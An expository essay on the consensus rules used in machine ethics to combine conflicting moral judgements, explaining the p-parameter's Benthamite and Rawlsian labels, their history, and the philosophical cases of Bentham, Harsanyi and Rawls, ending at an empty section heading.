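# Benthamite and Rawlsian Principles for Combining Moral Judgements in Machine Ethics

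## How separate moral judgements are combined into one

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines act in line with moral standards. Many of these machines would serve a whole population, whose members disagree about right and wrong. Suppose five people rate an action on a scale from −1 (wrong) to 1 (right), and their ratings are −0.8, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Four people mildly approve and one strongly objects. A vote would be four to one in favour, but it would not reflect the strength of the objection. A machine that has to act on a single number needs some other rule to combine the five ratings, and somebody has to choose that rule.

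One family of rules for combining moral judgements has a single adjustable parameter, p. Researchers call the rule at p = 1 Benthamite, after Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism. They call the rule at p = ∞ Rawlsian, after John Rawls, the American political philosopher whose theory of justice centres on the position of the least advantaged.

### What people are asked to judge

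The ratings are usually narrower than an overall verdict on an action. In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022), each person rates an action under one named value at a time. In the paper's funeral example, a person from a Western culture would rate wearing black positively under respect, while someone from an Asian culture that favours white would rate it differently, because they both care about respect but interpret it in different ways. Each person also separately rates not performing the action, since inaction can deserve praise or blame too.

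People also differ over how much one value matters compared with another. Lera-Leri and colleagues represent this preference as a number from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means indifference. Someone who prefers environmental protection to economic development with a grade of 0.75 clearly but not absolutely favours the environment. The method first combines the ratings of actions, then separately combines the comparisons of values.

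A judgement is a number representing either how good or bad an action is or how much one value matters relative to another. A consensus is the single set of judgements that a rule returns for the whole group. Nobody has to hold those judgements, and the machine may end up with a number that none of the five people gave.

### Totals and the worst-off

Bentham's and Rawls's principles concern people's welfare, not ratings on a scale. Welfare means how well a person's life goes, on whatever measure a theory adopts. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making* (Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2024) illustrates the contrast between the two principles with a city that must build either a car park or a bike lane. Most residents drive, and the cyclists are the worst-off group.

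Suppose there are 80 drivers, each with a welfare of 6, and 20 cyclists, each with a welfare of 3. The car park would raise every driver to 7 and do nothing for the cyclists, a total gain of 80. The bike lane would raise every cyclist to 5 and do nothing for the drivers, a total gain of 40. Under the Benthamite principle, the city chooses the option with the greatest total welfare (or the smallest total loss), so it builds the car park. Under the rival principle, maximin, it chooses the option that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, so it builds the bike lane, which raises the lowest welfare from 3 to 5. Rawls's own principle is narrower than maximin because it applies only to social and economic inequalities, not to every choice a city or a machine might face.

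Both verdicts depend on interpersonal comparison, which means comparing one person's welfare with another's. To add up a total, the city has to compare gains, and to know that a cyclist's step from 3 to 5 is worth two of a driver's steps from 6 to 7. For maximin, it only has to compare levels, and to know that the cyclists are worse off than the drivers, before and after. Many economists have distrusted both kinds of comparison, but it is hard to combine rankings without them. Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of fairly modest conditions, and one of the main ways to avoid this result is to allow comparisons between people.

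### The consensus rule

In the consensus rule, distances between numbers stand where welfare stood. For a single action, the rule is to choose the number x that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

( Σᵢ |rᵢ − x|^p )^(1/p)

Here rᵢ is the rating that person i gives, so r₁ is −0.8 and r₅ is 0.5, and x is a candidate for the consensus. The vertical bars give the size of the gap between the two, regardless of which is higher. The symbol Σ denotes the sum of the results for all the people. The exponent p can take any value from 1 upwards, with infinity as the limit, and sets how much large disagreements count relative to small ones.

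A trial value shows the arithmetic. With x = 0, the five disagreements are 0.8, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. At p = 1 they simply add up, to 2.2, and the objector contributes 36 per cent of the sum. At p = 2 one squares them first; the squares add up to 1.18, of which the objector's share is 54 per cent, and the square root brings the score to about 1.09. As p grows without limit the score approaches 0.8, the largest single disagreement, and the other four people drop out of it. Every possible x has a score of this kind, and the consensus is the x with the lowest. (For any finite p the final root has no effect on which x that is. It keeps the score on the same scale as the ratings, and it allows the score to settle on a definite number at infinity.)

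In the formula, the only basis for the names Benthamite and Rawlsian is that the rule minimises total disagreement at p = 1 and the largest disagreement at p = ∞, respectively.

The published versions handle many judgements at once. Each person supplies a table of numbers, and the sum runs over every cell and every person. If p is finite and no further condition links the cells, one can minimise each cell's part of the sum separately, so the five ratings are a fair small-scale version of the larger problem.

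The published versions also weight each person or group by social influence, such as a country's share of the population, but they apply the weight differently. Lera-Leri and colleagues raise the disagreement to the power p and then multiply it by the weight. The weight's effect disappears as p goes to infinity, so a populous country loses its extra influence at the Rawlsian end of the scale. Salas-Molina and colleagues raise both the weight and the disagreement to the power p, so the country keeps its extra influence there. The five people in the example have equal weights, so this difference does not affect them.

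### Where the names came from

The parameter predates its moral labels and was first applied to utilities, numbers for how much each member of a group gets out of each possible decision. In *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, Yu (1973) defined a "utopia point", which lists the highest utility that any available decision could give each person. Usually no decision gives everybody their best outcome at once, so every available decision falls short of this point. Yu measured the "group regret" of a decision by its distance from the utopia point, using a whole class of distance functions.

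Yu and Leitmann (1974), in *Compromise Solutions, Domination Structures, and Salukvadze's Solution*, index these distances by p and call one person's shortfall an individual regret. At p = 1, group regret is the sum of the individual regrets. The utopia point stays the same whatever the group decides, so minimising that sum is the same as maximising the sum of utilities. The 1970s method therefore matches the Benthamite principle at p = 1, provided the utilities measure welfare and one person's unit is worth the same as another's.

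The other end, p = ∞, is a poorer match for Rawls. There the method minimises the largest individual regret, which is the distance between what a person gets and the best they could have had. Someone who could have had 10 and gets 6 has a regret of 4, while someone who could have had at most 3 and gets 2 has a regret of 1. The first person has the larger regret, though the second is much worse off. Minimising the largest regret was therefore different from raising the worst-off even before anyone linked it to Rawls.

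The familiar interpretation of p as controlling the balance between the group and the individual also dates from this period. Freimer and Yu (1976), in *Some New Results on Compromise Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, found that small values of p emphasise "group utility" and that larger values give individual regrets more weight. They proved this for groups of two, under certain conditions, and constructed an example to show that the result is "almost impossible" to extend to larger groups. For a group of any size, p = 1 by definition gives the greatest sum of utilities, and p = ∞ gives the smallest maximum regret. Between these extremes, with three or more people, raising p is not guaranteed to trade some of the total utility for a smaller maximum regret.

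Yu and Leitmann saw no apparent reason to think any one solution concept superior to the rest, and they did not offer the method as a theory of what a group morally ought to do. They warned that a researcher might compute a compromise that the decision maker did not want. They also pointed out that the method compares different people's utilities, which some would reject, and that changing the units of one person's utility has the same effect as changing that person's weight. Using a common rating scale from −1 to 1 does not remove this difficulty. A rating of −0.8 from somebody who uses the ends of the scale freely may express no more disapproval than −0.4 from somebody cautious, but it produces a much larger disagreement in the formula.

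González-Pachón and Romero (2016) introduced the philosophers' names in *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles*. They presented three principles as special cases of minimising one distance, and proposed a way to mix the three and to measure how much of each a compromise sacrifices. In their work, which Salas-Molina and colleagues trace back to 1999, the distance is measured from each person's judgement to the consensus, and no longer from what a person gets to the best they could have got.

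That change is easy to overlook because the formula looks almost the same. In Yu's version the gap is something a person loses, whereas in the later version it is a difference of opinion, and a person may disagree with a consensus without being worse off. Salas-Molina and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the summed disagreement and describe the result at p = 1 as total welfare, but the calculation does not measure anyone's welfare. They also associate p = 1 with "maximum freedom", while Lera-Leri and colleagues associate it with maximum utility and the majority's point of view. These are three different ideas, and adding up disagreements does not by itself favour one of them.

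The Marxian case, described as maximum equity, requires a consensus from which everyone's weighted disagreement is equal. Lera-Leri and colleagues leave it out because it often has no solution. A single number can be equally far from at most two different ratings, so no x would satisfy the five people in the example.

The same group brought the rule into AI value alignment, which tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Most research there had assumed that a system would align with one set of values, either an individual's or a whole society's. Lera-Leri and colleagues wanted a method for people whose values conflict. González-Pachón and Romero's technique worked in practice only at p = 1 and p = ∞, but by restating the problem as a regression (fitting unknown numbers to data), they could compute a consensus for any p in between.

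Two years later, *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) generalised the rule to cover rankings, tables with any number of dimensions, and single numbers such as the ratings above. Salas-Molina and colleagues extended the rule to allow several values of p at once, so that each party to a decision could use its own.

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p "the ethical principle" and advise a decision maker on how to select its value, though it seems doubtful that a person could hold a moral position corresponding to a value such as 2.5. Salas-Molina and colleagues are more cautious, and grant that values other than 1, 2 and ∞ "may have a complex semantic interpretation".

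Two questions remain. The first, for moral philosophy, is whether maximising total welfare or helping the worst-off has better support when they require different choices. The second is whether p expresses either principle, since it governs only how distances between judgements add up. A reader convinced by Rawls would still have no reason to set p to infinity if the person who disagrees most with a consensus is not usually the worst off.

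## The Benthamite case for the greatest total

Jeremy Bentham made the classic case for maximising total welfare in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He judged every action, including every measure of government, by whether it tends to increase or reduce the happiness of the people it affects, and called this the principle of utility. He took happiness to consist of pleasure and the absence of pain. He considered a community a "fictitious body" of individual people, so its interest is just "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it".

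Chapter 4 of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* turns this into a procedure. For one person, the value of a pleasure or pain depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Someone assessing an act must also consider whether a pleasure is likely to lead to more pleasures ("fecundity") and to stay free of pains ("purity"). The seventh dimension is extent, the number of people the act affects. The legislator starts with one person, adds up the pleasures and the pains, and takes the balance. He repeats this for everyone concerned, adds up the good balances and the bad balances separately, and compares the two sums. Bentham did not expect anybody to do this before every decision, but he thought that actual deliberation became more exact the closer it came to this procedure.

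Bentham gave no argument for adding up people's happiness rather than combining it in some other way. He thought the principle of utility beyond proof, since "that which is used to prove every thing else, cannot itself be proved". His remark that the community is a fictitious body rules out a national good that belongs to nobody, but one could accept it and still hold that a community's interest depends on how happiness is spread among its members. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in Bentham to justify summing, and little more in his successor John Stuart Mill.

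### Everybody to count for one

The best-known statement of utilitarian equality is "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". Mill quoted it in *Utilitarianism* (1861) and called it Bentham's dictum. Ben-David, in *Security, Equality, Impartiality, and Bentham's Dictum* (2012), could not confirm that Bentham ever used those words. The nearest passage he found, in *The Rationale of Reward*, is about who should carry a public burden and gives one man's interest the same weight as another's. A closer match appears in the *Rationale of Judicial Evidence*, which Mill edited as a young man, where Bentham has every individual in the country "tell" for one and none for more. Mill's version is probably a polished form of that line.

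Mill took the dictum to mean that equal amounts of happiness are equally desirable, whoever feels them. A duke's toothache counts for as much as his servant's equally painful one, which was a radical thing to tell an eighteenth-century legislature. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian whom Ben-David quotes, added that the dictum only makes the goal precise and does not prescribe how to share things out. If an unequal distribution would produce more happiness, utilitarianism requires it. The dictum also does not guarantee anyone a minimum. *Utilitarianism, Rights and Equality* (2009) describes the usual reading, on which the legislator must include everybody's interests in the calculation but may then override any of them. In the example of the city with 80 drivers and 20 cyclists, the city still builds the car park, even though each cyclist's gain is counted at its full value.

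Commentators dispute whether Bentham cared about distribution only for its effect on the total. *A Note about Bentham on Equality and about the Greatest Happiness Principle* (1973) traces the view that he did through several commentators, including Leslie Stephen and A. J. Ayer. But in an 1831 passage quoted in *Bentham's binary form of maximizing utilitarianism*, Bentham made the aim of government the greatest happiness "of all of them, without exception, in so far as possible". He allowed the sacrifice of a few people's happiness only where an equal quantity for everyone was impossible. Gerald Postema, a philosopher of law, takes this as evidence that Bentham gave equality some weight of its own. The name "Benthamite" for a pure sum therefore fits Bentham's 1789 procedure better than his work as a whole.

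### Harsanyi's impartial observer

By the middle of the twentieth century, most economists had given up on summing people's happiness. John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-American economist, opened *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) by conceding that the "naïve" sum of measurable, comparable utilities had not survived the criticism of the Pareto school, economists who doubted that one could measure utility or compare it between people. He tried to restore the sum using the theory of choice under risk.

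Harsanyi published his first argument in 1953. Its first premise is that a moral judgement is a preference formed from an impartial position, which gives equal weight to everybody's interests. The second premise describes that position. An observer chooses between states of society without knowing who he will be, and has an equal chance of being anyone. He imagines each life with the tastes of the person who lives it, so he would judge a cyclist's life as the cyclist does. The third premise is that the observer is rational, which for Harsanyi means that he obeys expected utility theory. He gives each possible outcome of an option a number, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total.

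In the city, the observer has an 80 per cent chance of being a driver and a 20 per cent chance of being a cyclist. The car park would leave drivers at 7 and cyclists at 3, so its expected value is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.2. The bike lane would leave them at 6 and 5, which gives 5.8, so the observer chooses the car park. When the observer has an equal chance of being each person, the expected value is the total divided by the number of people, so in a population of fixed size the observer ranks options as Bentham would.

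This is a better argument than Bentham's because it derives the sum from two ideas that many people already accept, impartiality and rational choice under risk. Its weak point is the step from what a self-interested gambler would choose to what is morally best. A person may be entitled to take a 20 per cent risk of a bad life for himself, but the city would be imposing that life on 20 cyclists who never took the gamble. Rawls later argued that people behind a similar veil of ignorance would choose maximin, and Harsanyi attacked that choice as irrationally cautious.

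### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 argument, which doesn't use a veil of ignorance, makes three assumptions about lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. First, each person's ranking of the lotteries by how good they are for that person obeys expected utility theory. Second, the ranking of the lotteries by how good they are overall obeys it too. Third, the two kinds of ranking satisfy a Pareto condition: if one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

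Expected utility theory supplies the numbers. If someone finds an outcome B exactly as good as a coin toss between a better outcome A and a worse outcome C, then B lies halfway between the two. If A is 10 and C is 0, B is 5. Economists call these numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, after the two authors of the method. Harsanyi proved that under the three assumptions the overall value of any option, W, has the form

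W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

where u₁ is the first person's utility, a₁ is a positive weight, and so on for all n people.

The core of the proof starts with two lotteries that give each person the same expected utility. Neither is worse for anyone, so the Pareto condition makes them equally good overall. Overall value therefore depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between any two options, each person's expected utility is halfway between what the two options would give. Overall value is also halfway, because the overall ranking obeys expected utility theory too. Other odds shift both proportionally. Overall value therefore changes at a constant rate along a straight line from one list of utilities to another. Only weighted sums do this in every direction, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The weights are positive because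 an option that helps one person and leaves everyone else unaffected must count as an improvement.

Suppose that giving 10 units to Ann alone is worth 10 overall, and that giving 10 to Bob alone is worth the same. A coin toss between these outcomes is then also worth 10, and it gives each of them an expected 5. Giving both of them 5 for certain is just as good for each as the toss, so it must also be worth 10. Sharing equally is therefore worth no more than giving everything to one of them.

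People who care about equality might trace that result to either of two premises. One is the Pareto condition. A coin toss that gives 10 to Ann or Bob and nothing to the other has an expected value of 5 for each of them. The condition therefore ranks it above giving each of them 4.9, even though everyone knows in advance that one of them will end up with nothing. Greaves notes that people who value equality of welfare in itself have a principled reason to reject the condition.

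The economist Peter Diamond (1967) doubted that the overall ranking should obey expected utility theory. If an indivisible prize would do as much good for Ann as for Bob, the theory implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Ann. Most people would say the toss is fairer. A utilitarian can answer that being denied a fair chance is itself bad for Bob, so losing the toss and being passed over without one have different utilities. This answer preserves the theorem, but it requires counting fairness as part of how well Bob's life goes.

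The theorem also does not determine the weights. As in Yu and Leitmann's method, changing the units of Ann's utility has the same effect as changing her weight, so the three assumptions do not make a unit of her utility equal to a unit of Bob's. Greaves accepts this criticism and concludes that Harsanyi established at most a weighted utilitarianism.

Equal weights need a further symmetry premise, usually called anonymity, that overall value stays the same when people swap levels of welfare. Applying it requires knowing when two people have gained equally. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends such comparisons using an idea from the Victorian economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. Treating that increase as everyone's unit would give a common scale, but it would also favour people who can perceive finer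 differences in happiness. The theorem is still influential, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) cite it in *The Sign Estimator* to justify average utility as a target in training language models.

### What the theorem adds up

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different difficulty. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are numbers that predict how someone ranks gambles. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, and Harsanyi gave no reason to think the two scales match. Both must rank outcomes in the same order, since a better outcome gets a higher number on each, but the gaps between outcomes may differ in size.

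Suppose that welfare can be measured independently, and that for each person a certain welfare of 4 is exactly as good as a coin toss between 0 and 16. The toss averages 8, so this ranking of gambles is cautious. It corresponds to utilities that are the square roots of welfare, which gives 2 for the certain outcome and 0 or 4 for the toss. Suppose also that Ann and Bob have welfare of 9 and 1 in one outcome, and 5 and 4 in another. The first outcome has more total welfare, 10 against 9. But its utilities add up to 3 + 1 = 4, while those of the second add up to about 2.24 + 2 = 4.24, so Harsanyi's formula picks the second. In terms of welfare, this is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Harsanyi's theorem is therefore compatible with both the Benthamite view and prioritarianism, and does not by itself support one over the other.

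Harsanyi replied impatiently that if Sen agreed that society should maximise a weighted sum of these utilities, then refusing to call them welfare was an elaborate way of hiding that one was a utilitarian. Greaves concedes that Harsanyi missed Sen's point but thinks he was right to. Sen assumed, appealing to introspection, that people have an independent grasp of how large one gap in welfare is compared with another. Greaves doubts that words such as "well-being" and "happiness" were ever so exact. She argues that before decision theory, they settled which outcomes were better for a person, but not precisely how much better. On her view, the dispute is therefore about what "welfare" means, and Harsanyi was entitled to choose a scale and see what followed.

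Greaves answers the charge that Harsanyi had confused two well-defined quantities, but her reply also weakens the Benthamite case. If the welfare scale was unsettled until somebody chose it, then so was the difference between maximising total welfare and giving some priority to the worse off, and Harsanyi's theorem cannot count as a discovery that maximising the total is correct. Bentham's text fits her view only in part. Intensity has no natural unit, as she would predict, but duration does, and a person can be cautious about gambling with days of pleasure.

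The consensus rule is even further from Harsanyi's premises, because the people who supply its ratings do not rank lotteries. So even someone who fully accepts Harsanyi's theorem does not yet have a reason to add up the distances between those ratings, as the rule does at p = 1.

### The separateness of persons

Rawls's main complaint in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) was that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". It is reasonable to accept a painful hour at the dentist in return for years without toothache, because the same person has the pain and the benefit. Utilitarianism, he argued, applies this reasoning to a whole society, as if its members were one person. But if a cyclist bears the loss and a driver gets the gain, the driver's gain does not compensate the cyclist. Rawls objected to the very idea in Mill's gloss on the dictum, that it makes no difference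 who feels a given amount of happiness. Applied without limit, this idea also allows many small gains to outweigh one person's grave loss.

Harsanyi's theorem offers a partial answer. It starts with a separate ranking for each person, rather than merging people into one, and requires only that the overall ranking respect the individual rankings. If it merges people at all, it does so by assuming that society should rank lotteries as a single rational agent would, the assumption Diamond questioned.

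Utilitarians can also point out that every principle that allows trade-offs imposes losses on some people to benefit others. Maximin does this too when it rules out the drivers' car park, so the fact that gains and losses fall on different people cannot by itself count against adding them up. Bentham discussed the problem in the passage from *The Rationale of Reward* that Ben-David quotes. Where several people could share a burden, he wanted it divided equally among them. Where it cannot be divided, drawing lots removes the favouritism but does nothing for the suffering of whoever loses. He called it "palpably false" that the minority should give way to the majority when no sacrifice is necessary, but considered it just when a sacrifice is unavoidable. This would not have satisfied Rawls, whose objection is to the unavoidable cases.

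The most practical reply is that maximising total happiness usually helps the poor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015), Bentham saw that each equal addition to a person's wealth adds less happiness than the last, which economists now call diminishing marginal utility. He imagined a prince as rich as a thousand labourers combined, and thought the prince would probably be no more than five or ten times as happy as one of them. If equal percentage rises in income bring equal gains in welfare, an extra £1,000 a year does nearly ten times as much good for someone on £10,000 as for someone on £100,000. A government that cares only about the total then has a strong reason to redistribute income, even though it doesn't value equality for its own sake.

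Bentham saw limits to this. He believed that losing a quarter of one's fortune takes away more happiness than doubling the fortune would add, and he ranked security of property above equality wherever they conflicted. The argument also depends on people getting similar amounts of welfare from the same money. In Sen's well-known counterexample, a disabled person gets less welfare from each pound than others do, so maximizing total welfare means giving him less money, although he is already worse off.

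More fundamentally, diminishing marginal utility is a fact about money, and figures in units of welfare already account for it. The figures in the city example are in those units, so the car park still has the greater total. The reply shows that Benthamites and Rawlsians will often agree about taxes, but it doesn't resolve their disagreement about welfare itself.

### Jeremy, a program that added up pleasure

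Bentham's procedure was among the first moral theories that people tried to program. In the mid-2000s the machine ethics researchers Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen wrote a program called Jeremy that advised a user on which of several actions to take. The user estimated, for each action and each person it would affect, how intense the pleasure or displeasure would be (from 2 to −2), how long it would last and how likely it was. The program multiplied the three numbers for each person, added the results and recommended the action with the highest total. An action that gave one person a 50 per cent chance of three days of strong pleasure, and another an 80 per cent chance of one day of mild displeasure, would score 2 × 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 2.2.

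Jeremy directly covered four of Bentham's seven dimensions: intensity, duration, certainty and extent. The user had to supply the estimates, which was the difficult part. The Andersons soon adopted a theory with several competing duties, partly because a system that maximises net pleasure may sacrifice one person for the greater good, and partly because it ignores what people deserve for their past conduct. Jeremy was still closer to Bentham's method than the consensus rule at p = 1, because the numbers it added were estimates of how people would feel.

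### The label "maximum freedom"

Salas-Molina and colleagues trace their "maximum freedom" label for p = 1 to Bentham's 1789 book. Yet they say the principle is relevant when an extra unit of welfare has the same social value whether it goes to a well-off group or a disadvantaged one. This condition is the equal weighting in Mill's dictum and does not involve freedom.

Bentham's account of liberty gives the label little support. In *Principles of the Civil Code*, he divided the happiness that law should promote into four subordinate aims: subsistence, abundance, equality and security. He left liberty off the list because he counted it as a branch of security. For him, personal liberty is security against certain injuries to the person, political liberty is security against injustice by members of the government, and both matter because they contribute to happiness. Equality, which the consensus-rule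 literature assigns to other principles, is itself one of the four aims.

The formula at p = 1 has no term for coercion or choice, so "equal weight" would be a more accurate label. In the example of the five ratings, the person who rated the action −0.8 has to live with the consensus at p = 1 as at any other value of p, and minimising the total disagreement does not make that person any freer. Bentham's economics does not justify the existing label either. He generally thought individuals the best judges of their own interests, and in his *Defence of Usury* he opposed a legal ceiling on interest rates. But those are conclusions about what tends to make people happy, and a utilitarian would drop them if the facts turned out otherwise.

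## The Rawlsian case for the worst-off

Rawls put liberty first, though Bentham had left it off his list of the aims of law. Rawls proposed two principles of justice for a society of free and equal citizens. The first gives every citizen the same basic liberties, including freedom of thought and conscience, the right to vote and the protection of the rule of law. The second permits social and economic inequalities on two conditions. People with similar talents and motivation must have similar prospects of reaching the better positions, whatever class they were born into. The inequalities must also be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society, a condition called the difference principle.

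The principles apply in a strict order. Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, ruled out trading a basic liberty for economic gain wherever a society can establish those liberties. A government could not take the vote away from a group that keeps blocking growth policies, even if growth would make the poorest richer. Fair opportunity comes next, so the difference principle applies only among arrangements that already secure equal liberties and fair opportunity. Rawls later wrote that nobody could take the difference principle seriously without these prior requirements.

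### How Rawls identifies the worst-off

Maximin ranks people by their welfare, but Rawls ranked them by their expectations of primary goods, the things citizens need whatever they want to do with their lives. He listed five kinds: the basic liberties; free movement and choice of occupation; the powers that go with positions of responsibility; income and wealth; and the social bases of self-respect, such as public recognition that everyone has equal rights. In a society that has secured equal liberties and fair opportunity, the least advantaged are the income class with the lowest expectations over a complete life.

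Rawls preferred primary goods to welfare as a measure of how well off people are because citizens have irreconcilable ideas about what makes a life go well. They can still agree that primary goods such as income and legal rights are useful, and they can check who has them. But this measure overlooks differences in what people can do with the same goods. Someone whose illness makes every day painful counts as no worse off than a healthy person with the same income and rights.

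The difference principle compares the prospects of groups, not named individuals. Suppose a society has two groups of equal size and can choose among three schemes of pay and taxation. The figures are the yearly incomes members of each group can expect over their lives.

| Scheme | Less advantaged group | More advantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Moderate inequality | £26,000 | £40,000 |
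| Steep inequality | £23,000 | £60,000 |

The difference principle selects moderate inequality, because the less advantaged group does better there than under either of the other schemes. The people at the bottom of one scheme need not be the people at the bottom of another. A Benthamite would probably choose steep inequality, partly because it produces the most money. It also produces more total welfare than moderate inequality if equal percentage rises in income bring equal gains in welfare, since moving from moderate to steep inequality raises the upper group's income by 50 per cent and lowers the other group's by about 12 per cent.

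Rawls applied the principle to the "basic structure" of society, meaning its constitution, property law, economic organisation and other main institutions. These affect people's prospects from the start of life, and even what they come to hope for. He did not offer the principle as a guide to the choices people make within those institutions.

### The original position

Rawls argued for his principles by asking what people would agree to under fair conditions, in an imagined setting he called the original position. In *A Theory of Justice*, nobody in this position knows their place in society, their class or their natural abilities. This veil of ignorance also hides people's religion and their idea of a good life, but they still know the general facts of economics and psychology. A person who doesn't know whether he is rich cannot press for a tax system that favours the rich.

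In Rawls's later version, each party to the agreement is a trustee representing one citizen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the parties choose from a list of the major conceptions of justice in the tradition of political philosophy. Rawls could therefore claim only that his principles are better than the others on the list, not that they are the best possible. The agreement must be unanimous and permanent. Researchers have since tried to imitate the veil of ignorance with real people, but Rawls meant it as a way to test arguments, not to predict how anyone would behave.

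Unlike Harsanyi's impartial observer, who has an equal chance of being anyone, Rawls's parties have no probabilities to calculate with.

### The maximin rule and its three conditions

Without probabilities, the parties need another way to choose. Rawls suggested the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst possible outcome is best.

Rawls illustrated the maximin rule with three decisions and three possible circumstances. The first decision loses $700 in the worst circumstance and gains $800 or $1,200 in the others. The second loses $800, or gains $700 or $1,400. The third gains $500, $600 or $800. The third is the maximin choice because its worst outcome is a gain of $500, while the others could end in a loss. If the three circumstances are equally likely, the third decision also has the highest average, about $633 against $433 for each of the others. Choosing by the highest average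 gives a different result only if the worst circumstance is less likely. With a 10 per cent chance of that circumstance and 45 per cent for each of the others, the second decision averages $865 and the third $680, but the third is still the maximin choice.

Rawls agreed that this would usually be a bad way to make decisions. He defended the rule only under three conditions, which he took from the economist William Fellner: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, has little to gain above the minimum that the rule guarantees, and faces intolerable outcomes under the alternatives.

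Rawls held that the parties behind the veil of ignorance have no reliable probabilities. They do not know how likely their society is to be rich or poor, tolerant or divided, and cannot list all the possibilities. They must also be able to justify their choice to their descendants, who might reasonably object to a gamble based on invented probabilities.

Harsanyi (1975) argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* that probabilities are harder to avoid than this suggests. He imagined offering someone a choice between two free bets, one that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays the same if the candidate loses. Whoever takes the first bet acts as if the candidate's chance of winning is at least one half, and whoever takes the second acts as if it is at most one half. By the same reasoning, someone who follows the maximin rule acts as if the worst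 outcome were certain, or nearly so.

Harsanyi's argument shows that the parties cannot escape responsibility for how much weight they give each possibility, but it does not show that the weights should be equal. To justify equal weights, he relied on either a principle of indifference (with no information, treat all possibilities as equally likely) or the moral requirement to give everyone's interests the same weight. In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) therefore treats the disagreement as one between moral ideals. On his account, Rawls's choice without probabilities expresses autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi's equal chances express impersonality, and decision theory alone cannot settle which to prefer.

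Rawls later gave probabilities only a minor role and relied on the other two conditions. If his two principles guarantee everyone equal liberties and an adequate income, the parties have little reason to risk that position for more. The alternative on the list, maximising average welfare with no other constraint, could lead to results they could not accept. For example, a large majority might gain enough from restricting a small minority's religion to outweigh the minority's loss. A trustee who does not know whether he represents a believer in that religion would be risking something the believer would not trade for any gain.

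This is a good argument for guaranteeing religious freedom, but it doesn't require the parties to be unusually cautious. Someone who maximises expected utility would make the same choice if utility falls steeply below the guaranteed minimum and hardly rises above it. Rawls accepted that the parties' reasoning could be described this way, but denied that this made his theory utilitarian, because the utility function would represent the needs of free and equal citizens rather than people's actual preferences.

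The argument also supports the difference principle less strongly than it supports the liberties. Suppose a rival conception secures the same liberties and fair opportunity, guarantees a minimum income, and only then maximises average welfare. None of its outcomes is intolerable, so one of the three conditions no longer holds. In 2001 Rawls acknowledged that reasoning from the maximin rule does little to support the difference principle. He called it a mistake to think that the principle depends on an extreme aversion to uncertainty, and partly blamed his own exposition.

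### Arguments that do not rest on caution

Rawls first appealed to reciprocity against this rival. Equal division is a natural starting point for people who regard one another as equals. In the example of the three schemes, both groups gain from moving to moderate inequality, so neither has reason to object. Moving on to steep inequality would give the upper group another £20,000 but leave the lower group £3,000 worse off. The difference principle rules out this step because the better-off may not gain at the expense of the worse-off. Rawls added that nobody deserves the talents they are born with. People may profit from them, but only on terms that also help those who were less lucky.

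One can accept this starting point and still choose steep inequality. The lower group would then have £23,000, more than the £20,000 it would get under equal division, so both groups still benefit. Requiring that everyone do better than under equality is also a kind of reciprocity, and it leaves room to maximise the total. Rawls conceded that he had not shown his own condition to be the only appropriate one, though he found it hard to imagine another. He still needed a reason to protect the lower group's last £3,000.

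Rawls's argument from publicity concerns what citizens can verify. A conception of justice has to settle disputes between people who distrust one another, and they are likely to suspect any estimate of average welfare from someone who stands to gain by it. Income and legal rights are easier to observe. Harsanyi granted that the difference principle needs fewer comparisons between people, and he recommended maximin as a useful approximation in research on taxation. He did not think this made it a better moral principle, because he thought the uncertainties of utilitarianism reflected real moral complexity. Rawls's advantage is also limited, because although anyone can see what the lowest income class earns, finding the tax system that would raise its prospects the most requires disputed economic predictions. Rawls himself said that it is far harder to tell whether a society satisfies his second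 principle than his first.

The parties must also consider what Rawls called the strains of commitment. Their agreement is permanent, and they cannot make it in good faith if they expect the people they represent to be unable to live by it. Under steep inequality, the lower group would have to accept less throughout their lives so that the better-off could have even more. Under the difference principle, the upper group would give up a larger sum but still be better off than everyone else. Rawls thought the demand on the lower group was greater because it depends on sympathy with the better-off, which he considered a weaker motive than the disposition to return benefits.

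The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron suggested that a guaranteed income high enough to meet basic needs might keep these strains manageable. Rawls agreed that it would prevent people from becoming so resentful that they turned to violence, but he worried that people at the bottom might still withdraw from public life and no longer regard society's principles as their own. He may have been right, but this is a prediction about psychology, and he also allowed that the incomes guaranteed under the two conceptions might be much the same in practice. The case for the difference principle over this rival therefore has some force but is not decisive, and Rawls did not claim that it was.

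### Three ideas that share a name

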